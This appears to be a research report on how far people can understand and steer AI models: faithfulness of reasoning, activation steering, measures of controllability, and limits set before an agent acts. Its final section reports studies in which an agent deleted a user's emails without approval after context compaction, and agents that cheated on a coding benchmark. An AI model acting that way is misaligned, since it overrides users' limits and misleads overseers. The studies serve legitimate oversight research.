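| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
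| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of these cases. The figures for the working text are probably too high, because it typically runs to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and can contain keywords such as "source" and "pattern" for other reasons. Some responses may also have been wrong in the same way without the hint. The gap between the two texts is still wide, and it varied by model from 19.6% of responses for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

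### Whether people understand the reasoning

Even complete working text helps only a reader who can tell which parts mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on school arithmetic that the models always solved. They removed one sentence from a model's reasoning, kept the rest, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence differed in meaning, the later sentence depended on the removed one:

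s_c → s_t if and only if M(q, s₁…s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁…s_{t−1} without s_c).

Here q is the question, s_c is the removed sentence, s_t is the later sentence, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". Levy and colleagues switched off random sampling, so chance could not cause the difference.

Eighty people with university degrees then had to find the influential sentence among four candidates, 50 times each. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and experience with AI made no difference. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

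One question shows why the task is so hard. A runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was a filler sentence in which the model proposes to go through the problem step by step, rather than the more obvious candidate, the sentence that restates the distance. Presumably the model could do without the restatement because the question already gives the distance, whereas the filler set up the kind of sentence that came next.

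That makes the test strict. A reader who misjudges which sentence triggered another can still learn from the text that the model multiplied 60 by nine. The result is a bigger problem for a user who wants to correct an agent by editing its reasoning, because that user has to know which sentence to edit.

### Whether the explanation identifies something changeable

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have altered the result. For a refused loan applicant, that might be an income 3,000 dollars higher. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, point out that such an explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model but useless in practice, for instance if the decisive feature is the applicant's age. Methods that search only among feasible changes avoid this problem. However,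 they leave the lender's criteria unchanged, so the applicant can control her own application but not the system that judges it.

Developers can change the model itself, and it seems natural to first find the part responsible for a behaviour and then alter it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that is now very old.

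They located facts by causal tracing. In an example from the paper, GPT-J completes a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Random noise added to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then copy internal activity from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, at one place in the network at a time, and measure the recovery:

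tracing effect = p(true answer | noise, restored activity) − p(true answer | noise).

A large effect suggests that the restored place carries the fact. To edit a fact, they changed the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer, and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before).

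Knowing where tracing localised a fact gave almost no help in predicting which edits would work. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the sixth layer, the usual place to edit GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

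Part of the explanation may be that editing worked almost everywhere. Average scores exceeded 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. This matters for control because a developer could overwrite a fact without knowing where the model stored it. Localisation had still been of some use, since averaged tracing results had originally led to the choice of the sixth layer. Hase and colleagues also devised a variant of the task that resembles tracing more closely. In that variant, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

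Later work shifted from single facts to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers give each feature a label, such as "bridges", and can amplify it while the model writes. If the label is right, this ought to be control through understanding. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared it with simpler methods on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model graded every response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

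score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or zero if any grade is zero.

A response that is full of bridges but ignores the question therefore scores zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, worked best, followed by further training of the model. Sparse autoencoders, which are built to interpret those internals, did poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this result. They used labelled examples to select and label the features, and the same kind of autoencoder then came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, on the same benchmark. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from poorly chosen or wrongly labelled features, and so from explanations that were not accurate enough. Jørgensen and Hansen do not claim to have beaten prompting. Their result suggests that interpretation can help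 with control but has to compete with prompting. The benchmark also measures how well a method can add a concept, whereas a user who wants an assistant to keep prices out of its emails needs to remove one.

### Whether the person has access to the control

A developer may learn from an explanation that a model needs different training data, but a doctor or loan officer who reads the same explanation cannot retrain the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues' main complaint about the practical use of most explanation methods is that they reveal something about a model without specifying what can be modified, by whom and within what limits.

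They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Thirteen (38.2%) said they could not integrate explanations into their workflows or that doing so was a challenge; the paper describes this answer both ways. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The sample is small enough that one person changes each figure by about three percentage points. Still, 76.5% found explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Their most common goals were to understand patterns in data, increase trust and debug models. Only debugging clearly requires the ability to change something, so a method could help many of these people without giving them any control.

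Users outside the development team have fewer options. *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) draws on 11 surveys of the field to list what explanations tell people and what people can do in response. It identifies ten categories of information and many possible changes in what a user believes or intends, but only seven distinct actions within the explanation interface, such as requesting more detail, and six outside it, such as asking another person for help or giving up the system. Information about who is responsible for a model, which a user would need to complain, appeared in no more than two papers.

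The experiment on Einstein also depended on access to the models' reasoning. Hao and colleagues could write into it because they ran open models, and they left out closed models, whose reasoning text is not publicly accessible. If the provider of a closed product shows a detailed account of the reasoning, an ordinary user can read it but has no way to edit it.

Even developers with full access to a model may be unable to act on a faithful explanation. Chung and colleagues note that a faithful explanation of one decision may not contain enough information to control the model. A developer can relabel data, retrain the model or add filters, but has no guarantee that the misbehaviour will stop or that nothing else will change.

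### The case against control without understanding

Barbosa and Barbosa argue in *You should not control what you do not understand* that adding controls without explanations is dangerous, even if people can steer what they cannot explain. People usually learn a tool by trying things out, which is safe as long as they can reverse their actions. This works badly with an AI model, they argue, because its behaviour may be too complex to learn by trial and error, and users rarely know what data went into it or which inputs it handles well. Trying an unfamiliar setting may then do real harm. They conclude that users should understand the model's behaviour before they get control over it.

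Barbosa and Barbosa argue for this risk without testing it experimentally. More control can leave a user worse off. For example, a user annoyed by newsletters might set the assistant's filter to "strict" and discover only in April that the setting also filters automated mail from the tax office.

The user, however, did not know what the setting does. They could have learned this from a list of the 212 messages that "strict" would have removed last month, but not from an account of how the model classifies mail. Sarkar makes a similar point about a system that writes spreadsheet formulas. Its users need to know what the formula does, whether it is right and how to fix it, and a description of how the language model works may only confuse them. Barbosa and Barbosa's own reasoning fits this reading, since they value understanding for helping people foresee outcomes and avoid risky changes.

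How much someone needs to know also depends on the type of control. A person who has no idea how the model works can safely block outgoing mail, provided no urgent reply is due. Changing how a model behaves in general requires much more knowledge, as Barbosa and Barbosa acknowledge when they distinguish control over outcomes from control over models.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts should verify a system's results instead of explaining them after the fact. Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If the simpler model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be opaque and would need no explainer. If it is not, nobody knows how far to believe its explanations. To verify results, qualified people compare them with established knowledge and real outcomes, without making any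 claim about how the system works internally. Afroogh and colleagues therefore distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can be based on consistent performance alone.

The dilemma is too simple, because a partial explanation can be unfaithful in most respects and still be accurate about the one thing a user has to decide. But the case for testing does not depend on the dilemma. A test shows directly what happens when someone uses a control, which is what the user of the "strict" filter needed to know.

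Testing, like a dry run, tends to miss rare faults. If a setting causes a serious mistake in a share p of independent runs, the number of runs n needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake must satisfy

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs in one run out of 20, a tester needs 59 runs. For a mistake that occurs in one run out of a thousand, the tester needs 2,995. A developer can automate that many runs, but no user will do them by hand. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble later use. If an agent archives all mail that arrives before 8 a.m., for example, tests on afternoon mail will not reveal it, however many are run.

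Explanations, even unreliable ones, are most useful for suggesting what to test. A developer who suspected the wolf classifier of relying on snow could check by running it on a few pictures of wolves on grass. The explanation does not have to be trustworthy, because the developer draws the conclusion from the test. Testing can therefore replace explanation for common effects under familiar conditions. For rare faults and unfamiliar conditions, testers need some idea of what to test, which an explanation can provide.

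### Controls that do nothing

Testing also shows whether a control works at all. Adenuga (2024), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, cites *The Illusion of Control*, a study by Vaccaro and colleagues in which controls with no real effect brought benefits similar to those of real ones, such as greater satisfaction. Game designers use the same illusion to let players feel they are shaping a fixed story. Adenuga suggests it could help in low-stakes settings, such as training environments, when a system cannot act on the user's input.

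A false control in a game at worst leads players to overestimate their influence on the plot. In an assistant that can access a mailbox, a false control is more serious because the user may rely on it instead of a permission that works. Companies also have a motive to offer false controls. Barbosa and Barbosa observe that people want the ability to affect decisions even when they do not want to use it, and that developers may be tempted to give them controls to keep them satisfied.

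In a generative system, it is unusually hard to notice that a control has no effect. If a user moves a slider from "formal" to "friendly" and requests a letter again, random sampling will change the wording even if the slider is connected to nothing, and a user who expects a friendlier letter may well read the new one that way. On an ordinary machine, users can tell that a dial is disconnected because turning it changes nothing.

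User satisfaction is therefore no evidence of control. A better test is to generate perhaps 20 letters from the same request at each setting and ask readers who do not know the settings to sort them. If they do no better than chance, the slider has no effect that a reader would notice. For an agent, the tester should compare actions instead of wording. For example, the tester can set the assistant a task that gives it a reason to write to a stranger, run the task with "never contact new people" on and then off, and count the messages sent each time.

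## Steering generated text and images

A friendliness slider that passes a blind test has some effect, but perhaps not the one the user wants. It may make a letter to a supplier gushing, or make it friendly but twice as long. To judge how well people can steer a generative system, a tester has to compare the output with what the user wanted and check for changes the user didn't ask for.

### What each control changes

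A prompt changes the model's input text but not its weights, so the same model calculates different probabilities for what comes next. Examples in the prompt work the same way. If a user pastes in two earlier letters to a supplier, the model tends to continue in their style, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Sampling settings take effect after the model has calculated its probabilities. The best known is temperature, T, which changes each probability p_i to

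p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T).

Suppose the model gives "Dear" a probability of 80% as the first word of the letter and "Hello" 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, "Dear" rises to 94%, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 67%. Near zero, the software always picks the most likely word, which researchers call greedy decoding. Temperature controls how much the letters vary, but a user who wants "Hello" has to ask for it. Image models start from noise set by a random seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed.

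Structural conditions restrict the form of the output. Some image models accept a sketch and follow its outlines, while the prompt determines the rest. For text, the software can block any token that would break a required format, such as a form with fields for a date and a recipient. This guarantees that the form has a date, but the date may still be wrong.

With direct editing, the user selects part of the output and the system regenerates only that part. For images, this is called inpainting. Activation steering changes the values that the model calculates internally while it generates.

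| Control | What it changes | Who can usually use it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and examples | The text the model works from | Anyone |
| Sampling settings | How the software chooses among the model's probabilities | Developers, and users of some specialist tools |
| Structural conditions | The forms the output may take | Developers, and users of some image tools |
| Direct editing | The selected passage or region | Users of products with a suitable editor |
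| Activation steering | The model's internal values | Whoever runs the model, or users to whom they offer a slider |

Most people who use a language model can control it only through text (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*).

### Activation steering

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a friendliness control, a developer runs the model on friendly and unfriendly letters, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The software then adds the resulting vector, v, at every token:

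steered activation = F(steered activations so far, current token) + λv,

where F is the model's ordinary calculation and λ sets the strength. A negative λ makes the letters less friendly.

Prompts also shift activations as a side effect of changing the text. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measures this shift by comparing activations with and without a steering prompt and trains small models to reproduce it.

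Mishra and colleagues prove that almost surely no prompt can produce exactly the internal state that steering produces. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so only finitely many prompts exist, and each produces particular points in a continuous space of activations. Adding a steering vector moves the activations off these points, and the probability that they land exactly on another is zero. Even a vector designed to hit such a point will almost surely miss at the next token.

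This result concerns only exact matches, so a prompt might still come close to a steered state, and the proof does not cover the rounding of stored numbers. Different internal states can lead to the same words, so a user who can't reproduce a steered state may still get the same letter, even if only by asking the model to copy it out.

The change can also be very large. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the change that occurs naturally when a model switches tasks. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as large in a Llama model. When scaled to the natural size, they had little effect. So even if a slider makes letters friendlier, the model may not be in the state in which it normally writes friendly letters, and the way it responds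 to prompts may be a poor guide to how it behaves when steered.

Whether steering beats prompting depends on the goal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average trait score for personality traits of 90.8 with steering and 87.9 with prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Apparently, steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge. Prompting had also beaten steering on AxBench, where the task was to add a concept to a text.

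Steering one concept can affect others. *MidSteer* (2026) describes an attempt to make an image model draw motorcycles whenever a prompt asked for horses. A standard steering method did this, but it failed on prompts for motorcycles and cows, and noticeably changed pictures of dogs.

### Reachable sets and controllability

All these methods assume that the desired output is available through the control in question. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, developed a way to test that assumption, and released it as an open-source toolkit. They treat a conversation with a model as a control process, in which the user provides an input at each turn and the model's response becomes the new state. A measurement then turns the response into a value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1:

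x_t = φ(x_{t−1}, …, x_0; u_{t−1}, …, u_0) and y_t = h(x_t).

Here x_0 is the starting text, the u's are the user's inputs, φ is the model, x_t is its output at turn t, h is the measurement and y_t is the measured value. Applied to measured values, the reachable set at turn t is

R(x_0, U, t) = {y : some u_0, …, u_{t−1} in U gives y_t = y},

where U is the set of permitted inputs. A reachable set depends on its starting point. For example, a model might be able to write a very informal letter when a conversation opens with "hey" but not when it opens with a legal notice. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a system controllable on a set of values only if every value in the set is reachable from every starting point.

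A controllable system may still be awkward to use. If a request for 20% formality reliably produces 70%, and a request for 70% produces 20%, users can get both levels but are unlikely to guess which request produces which. Such a system lacks what Cheng and colleagues call calibration, which means that the output follows the request. They measure calibration with the correlation between requested and produced values and with the mean absolute error, the average distance between the two.

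#### The sampling bound

Nobody can try every input, so the toolkit estimates a reachable set by sampling. It divides the range of possible values into N intervals and ignores any interval that the sampled inputs reach with a probability below p. If δ is the acceptable risk of missing at least one of the others, the number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

This extends the calculation for rare faults from a single fault to N intervals. The probability that all m samples miss a given interval is at most (1 − p)^m, so the probability of missing at least one interval is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the logarithmic term. The term N is needed because m samples can cover at most m intervals.

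If formality is divided into ten intervals, with p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.005) / log(0.95) ≈ 103.3, so a tester needs 104 samples. The bound on the risk would be 5.1% with 103 samples and is 4.8% with 104. Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure for this case 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, and found that about 40 samples would have been enough. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for any model.

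If an interval is missing from the estimate, the sampled inputs reach it less than 5% of the time, if at all. With p = 0.01, the same calculation requires 528 samples.

Testing controllability is more expensive, because it means repeating the procedure from many starting points and keeping only the values that all of them reached. No sample can establish that a value is reachable from every starting point, so Cheng and colleagues look for values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of them. The number of starting points k must satisfy

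k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how many values wrongly remain in the estimate and δ_C is the risk of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, where δ_R is the risk of error in each reachable set. These risks add up quickly, so each reachable set has to be much more reliable than the final result. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, for example, a tester could reach 95% confidence with 64 starting points and 198 samples from each, or 12,672 conversations in total. A developer can automate this for formality scores, but it would be hard to do for a quality that only people can judge.

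### What the tests found

Cheng and colleagues tested three small language models: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. To test control of formality, they asked for a story with a specific level of formality, such as 25.65%, and used a separate neural network to score the result. If the score missed the target, they gave the model both values and asked it to try again, for up to five turns. Another model wrote the opening of each conversation.

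Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable, and all tended to produce formal text. Adding five examples made two of the models much more controllable. The table shows the share of requested values that was controllable after five turns when the first prompt contained examples.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Below 100% | 100% | 100% |
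| An even or odd number, as requested | Below 100% | 100% | Below 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| An average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success at one task did not reliably predict success at another. Qwen3-4B could be steered to any level of formality, with a median error of 0.09, but it often answered requests about word length with stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it was not controllable because its success depended on how the conversation began, which an average accuracy can hide.

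Feedback did not always bring the output closer to the target. When asked for a story that was 96.31% formal, Qwen3-4B first wrote one that scored 99.72%. After being told that this was too formal, it changed a few words at a time, and its scores stayed above 99.6%. Its fifth attempt was identical to its second. The model often overshot the target or got stuck.

In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were more controllable. Without examples, even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for values picked at random.

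Cheng and colleagues asked image models for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background, using 80 kinds of object. The best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. The number of objects it drew had a correlation above 0.9 with the number requested, but it was not accurate enough for a user who wants exactly seven apples. The models also had trouble placing an object in a particular corner and tended to put it in the centre.

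Colour saturation shows why calibration matters. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, could produce the whole range from grey to vivid, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues describe saturation as "not controllable" in their main text, although their detailed results show the values were reachable. The difference between unreachable and poorly calibrated hardly matters to a user, who could generate pictures until one had the right saturation but would not be helped by asking for a percentage.

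Cheng and colleagues stress that these figures apply only to the prompts, starting texts and measurements in the experiments. Someone might steer Qwen3-4B better by asking for "a note to a close friend" than by asking for 12% formality. The formality scorer and the program that counted objects can also make mistakes. All the language models were small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models. But the tasks were much simpler than most requests, and a model that fails them is unlikely to write a letter that is brief, firm and polite.

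### What a model can make and what people can get from it

A reachable output is useful only if somebody can find the inputs that lead to it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, studied how often people succeed. By "reachable" they mean roughly what users manage to obtain in practice, whereas in the formal definition it is enough that suitable inputs exist. They divide a user's disappointment into two gaps:

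best conceivable − result = (best conceivable − best producible) + (best producible − result).

The first gap on the right arises because the model cannot make what the user wants, and the second is a failure of steering. Most benchmarks for image models measure only how good or varied the images are, which relates to the first gap. To isolate the second, Vafa and colleagues used target images that the model could already make. They had the model generate an image from a random caption, showed it to a person, and asked them to reproduce it with the same model.

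In a test of ten image models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images, with five attempts at each. Other people rated the results and said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the original than the first in 62% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

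Some of that modest improvement was due to chance. Vafa and colleagues gave each person's first prompt to a language model and had it write variations without seeing either image. With the same number of attempts as the person, these variations achieved 52% of the improvement between the person's first and best images. With 20 attempts, they achieved 87%. Much of the apparent benefit of learning to prompt may therefore come from trying again and keeping the best result.

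Judges found that the first prompt described the original image better than the new one in 54% of cases, so poor descriptions do not fully explain the results. The new image fitted the prompt no better than the original, which the model had made from a different caption. Letting people choose the seed as well as the prompt did not change their results significantly, which suggests that randomness was not the main cause either. Restricting a model to a single seed made it easier to steer but reduced what it could produce, and a model that could make only one image would be perfectly steerable but almost useless.

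A smaller experiment used five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants saw a news headline and the model's rewrite of it in a particular style, then tried to get the model to reproduce the rewrite. They could not use words that appeared only in the rewrite, which prevented them from dictating it. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and later attempts were better than earlier ones no more often than chance.

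The test by Vafa and colleagues is harder than everyday use in that few people need one exact picture, and many would accept any pleasant harbour at sunset. But it is also easier in some ways, because participants could see the picture they were aiming for. A user with only a vague idea might do worse. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow prompts more closely.

### Missed targets and side effects

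A model that misses its target may have changed the right quality too much or too little, or changed something else as well. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors for rewritten texts. It measures reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The original text, the user's goal and the model's output are then the points z₀, z* and ẑ in a four-dimensional space, and the steering error is the distance between goal and output, ‖z* − ẑ‖.

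They split this error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

miscalibration = (error along the requested direction) / ‖z* − z₀‖,

orthogonality = (error at right angles to it) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as a proportion of the total movement. Suppose a user asks for a text that is harder to read by 0.3 and otherwise unchanged, and the model makes it harder by 0.2 but also more formal by 0.2. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33, and orthogonality is 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.71.

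The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each request concerned three of the four qualities, in phrases such as "slightly more formal" or "much shorter". Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly across the possible combinations because ordinary chat records contain many requests for longer, more formal texts but few for shorter, more formal ones.

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random outputs. Larger models were better at judging how much to change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. But side effects remained large. Even the best Llama model had a median orthogonality of 0.718, similar to the worked example.

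When asked to make texts harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make them more formal. The two often go together in ordinary writing, though the measures allow them to vary separately. The steering error was 0.404 for requests that matched this tendency and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as making a text harder to read but less formal. Users with unusual requests can therefore expect less control than the average suggests.

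More detailed prompts did little to reduce side effects, even when they included an instruction not to change anything else. Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. The best of four from the 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. So the small model could produce better rewrites, but it seldom did so on the first try. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a way to pick the best attempt, and the experiment used a formula based on the exact goal.

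Chang and colleagues also trained the small model to reduce its steering error, using only reading difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but mean orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. This comparison favors the untrained model, which avoided side effects on 13.2% of the texts by returning them unchanged. After training, requests that went against the usual link between difficulty and formality no longer had more side effects than requests that followed it. This was mainly because side effects increased from 0.216 to 0.322 on requests that followed the link, while they barely changed on the others.

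### Recognising what one wants

These experiments gave every user or test program a definite goal. But a person revising a letter often senses that something is wrong and cannot name the problem until they see a better version. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) cites research suggesting that people often form preferences while comparing options rather than recalling existing ones. An interface that shows alternatives lets users recognise a change they want instead of having to recall and describe it in a prompt.

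Vafa and colleagues tested this idea with image variations. After one text prompt, the system showed two altered versions of the picture, and the user picked one or kept the current one, for a total of five attempts. One version of the system learned how large the alterations should be by training with simulated users. Five hundred people used Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the study. Some reproduced ordinary pictures and others abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe.

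| Method | Ordinary pictures: last better than first | Average gain in similarity | Tile patterns: last better than first | Average gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing variations | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing variations, trained system | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The trained system's average gain was more than twice that from rewriting prompts. The system was trained and scored with the same automatic similarity measure, which may exaggerate its advantage over the untrained version. But the untrained version also beat prompt rewriting, without having been tuned to that measure.

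Variations show users what is available but give them little control over what comes next. Sliders let them choose a direction and how far to go in it. Mallavarapu and Gu built DimSteer, a writing tool that automatically creates sliders for each prompt. It has the model write several versions, records the activations and calculates the directions in which they vary most. A second model labels each direction, for example as "warmth", and moving the slider steers the activations in that direction. Because the label may be wrong, the tool also shows sample text for both ends of the slider, highlights what has changed in the draft, and lets the user reset it.

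Sixteen people used both DimSteer and a prompt-only version running on the same model. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with DimSteer's sliders, and 15 of them said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. But they felt about equally successful with both tools, so the study is evidence that the sliders made steering easier, but not that they improved the letters. Each slider adjustment took nearly 15 seconds on average, which makes it tedious to try out small changes.

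*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes sliders that change an image by altering the numerical representation of the prompt, for instance to make a face smile more or a picture look more like a cartoon. The method assumes that the model can produce both extremes, so if the model cannot draw a convincing cartoon, moving the slider towards "cartoon" will not produce one.

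Local editing is the most direct remedy for side effects. Mallavarapu and Gu cite DirectGPT, a system in which users edit particular parts of a text instead of writing a new prompt for the whole. If the software replaces only the selected paragraph, the others stay exactly as they were, whatever the model does, which an instruction to change nothing else can't guarantee. Good editing tools also make mistakes easier to correct, in line with Microsoft guidelines that recommend making it easy to dismiss, edit or recover from an AI system's errors.

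Within the selected part, the model can still fail to make the requested change or alter something the user wanted to keep. Confining the change to that part can also make the text inconsistent, because parts of a text depend on one another. If a user has the assistant move a meeting to Tuesday in the first paragraph of a letter, the letter may still end with "See you on Thursday".

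## Setting limits and plans before an agent acts

A user can correct a mistake in a draft letter, but an agent may send the letter before the user sees it. The user and the deploying organisation therefore have to exercise much of their control before the agent runs, by deciding what it should do, what it can access and when it must check with them.

### From the task statement to the conditions for returning

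Control in advance starts with the task statement. Given the instruction "Clear the inbox and move Thursday's meeting with the supplier to next week", the model has to guess which messages it may remove and which days would suit. It has less to guess if the user writes "Archive newsletters more than a week old, leave all other mail alone, and offer the supplier Tuesday or Wednesday afternoon".

Standing rules apply beyond the current task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such a rule a side constraint. Removing it leaves the goal unchanged but changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable. In one example, a user asks an agent to email Sarah that the user will be late, and to show a draft before sending anything from now on. The rule still applies after the agent has emailed Sarah.

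Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and on which data. They can also limit what it does with a tool. A mail account might let the assistant archive messages but not delete them, and write only to the supplier's address. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent from Microsoft whose users can list the sites it may visit freely. The agent works in its own browser, which has none of the user's saved logins, so it cannot order anything through the user's shop accounts unless somebody logs it in.

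Budgets cap the number of actions, the number of messages, the money or the computing time that a run may use. They limit the size of a mistake even if nobody foresaw it:

greatest possible loss = actions allowed × greatest loss per action.

An agent that is allowed to make five payments of up to 40 euros each can waste at most 200 euros. This kind of limit gives little protection when a single action, such as sending an email, can do great harm.

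An expiry time ends a permission at a set moment. If the assistant's access to the calendar ends at six o'clock, a run that stalls in the afternoon cannot resume at midnight and move a meeting the user has already moved by hand. Without an expiry time, the permission lasts until somebody remembers to revoke it. However, an expiry time may end access before the assistant has finished moving a meeting.

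Finally, the user can state conditions under which the agent must check back with them, for instance if the supplier has no time next week. Software can detect some of these conditions. Magentic-UI, for example, asks the user before it opens a site that is not on the list of allowed sites. For other conditions, it relies on the model's judgement. Its developers, Mozannar and colleagues, told the lead model in ordinary language to ask the user when it needed clarification or was stuck, but to try everything else first. They arrived at this wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

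### Written limits and enforced limits

Most of these instruments can be either a sentence in the prompt or a check in the software. The sentence "Send no more than five messages" works only if it is still in the model's context at every step, and if the model interprets it as the user meant it and gives it enough weight. A counter that blocks the sixth message works regardless of what text the model produces, though the two may look equivalent to a user.

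A sentence that sets a limit can disappear during a long run. A model can process only so much text, so when a session nears the maximum, the harness usually replaces the history with a much shorter summary, a step called compaction. Wang and colleagues tested its effect on an inbox much like the one in this report's example. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest which emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

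In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the compaction summary had dropped the user's limit (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). When the user restated the limit in the first message after compaction, 13 sessions still ended in unauthorised deletions. Forgetting can't explain those 13, because the limit was in the latest message. The sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of saying "continue", so they are not 100 independent trials, and other models may do better.

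*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening an agent's context from the effect of losing its limits. It compares the full context with two kinds of summary, one that keeps what the agent may do, what it must not do and when it must ask, and one that leaves this out. Every model stayed within its limits in all runs with the full context or the faithful summary. Violations rose substantially only when the summary omitted the limits. The study tested the faithful summary in 100 runs, and a fault that occurs in 3% of runs would still be missed about 5% of the time in 100 independent runs. The result therefore does not conflict with the two violations that Wang and colleagues saw.

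How often summaries lose a limit depends on the setting. When Wang and colleagues inserted one side constraint into long histories of other material, the systems they tested kept it only 17% of the time on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports about 81% retention for 269 constraints from 44 real coding sessions. However, summaries dropped the constraints that matter for control, such as instructions about how to work and what not to do, about six times as often as specifications of what to build. The same paper followed three rules against cheating on a programming benchmark. Each compaction by GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three rules, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for the user's constraints. The agents had already begun to cheat before the first compaction, so the loss can't explain why they started.

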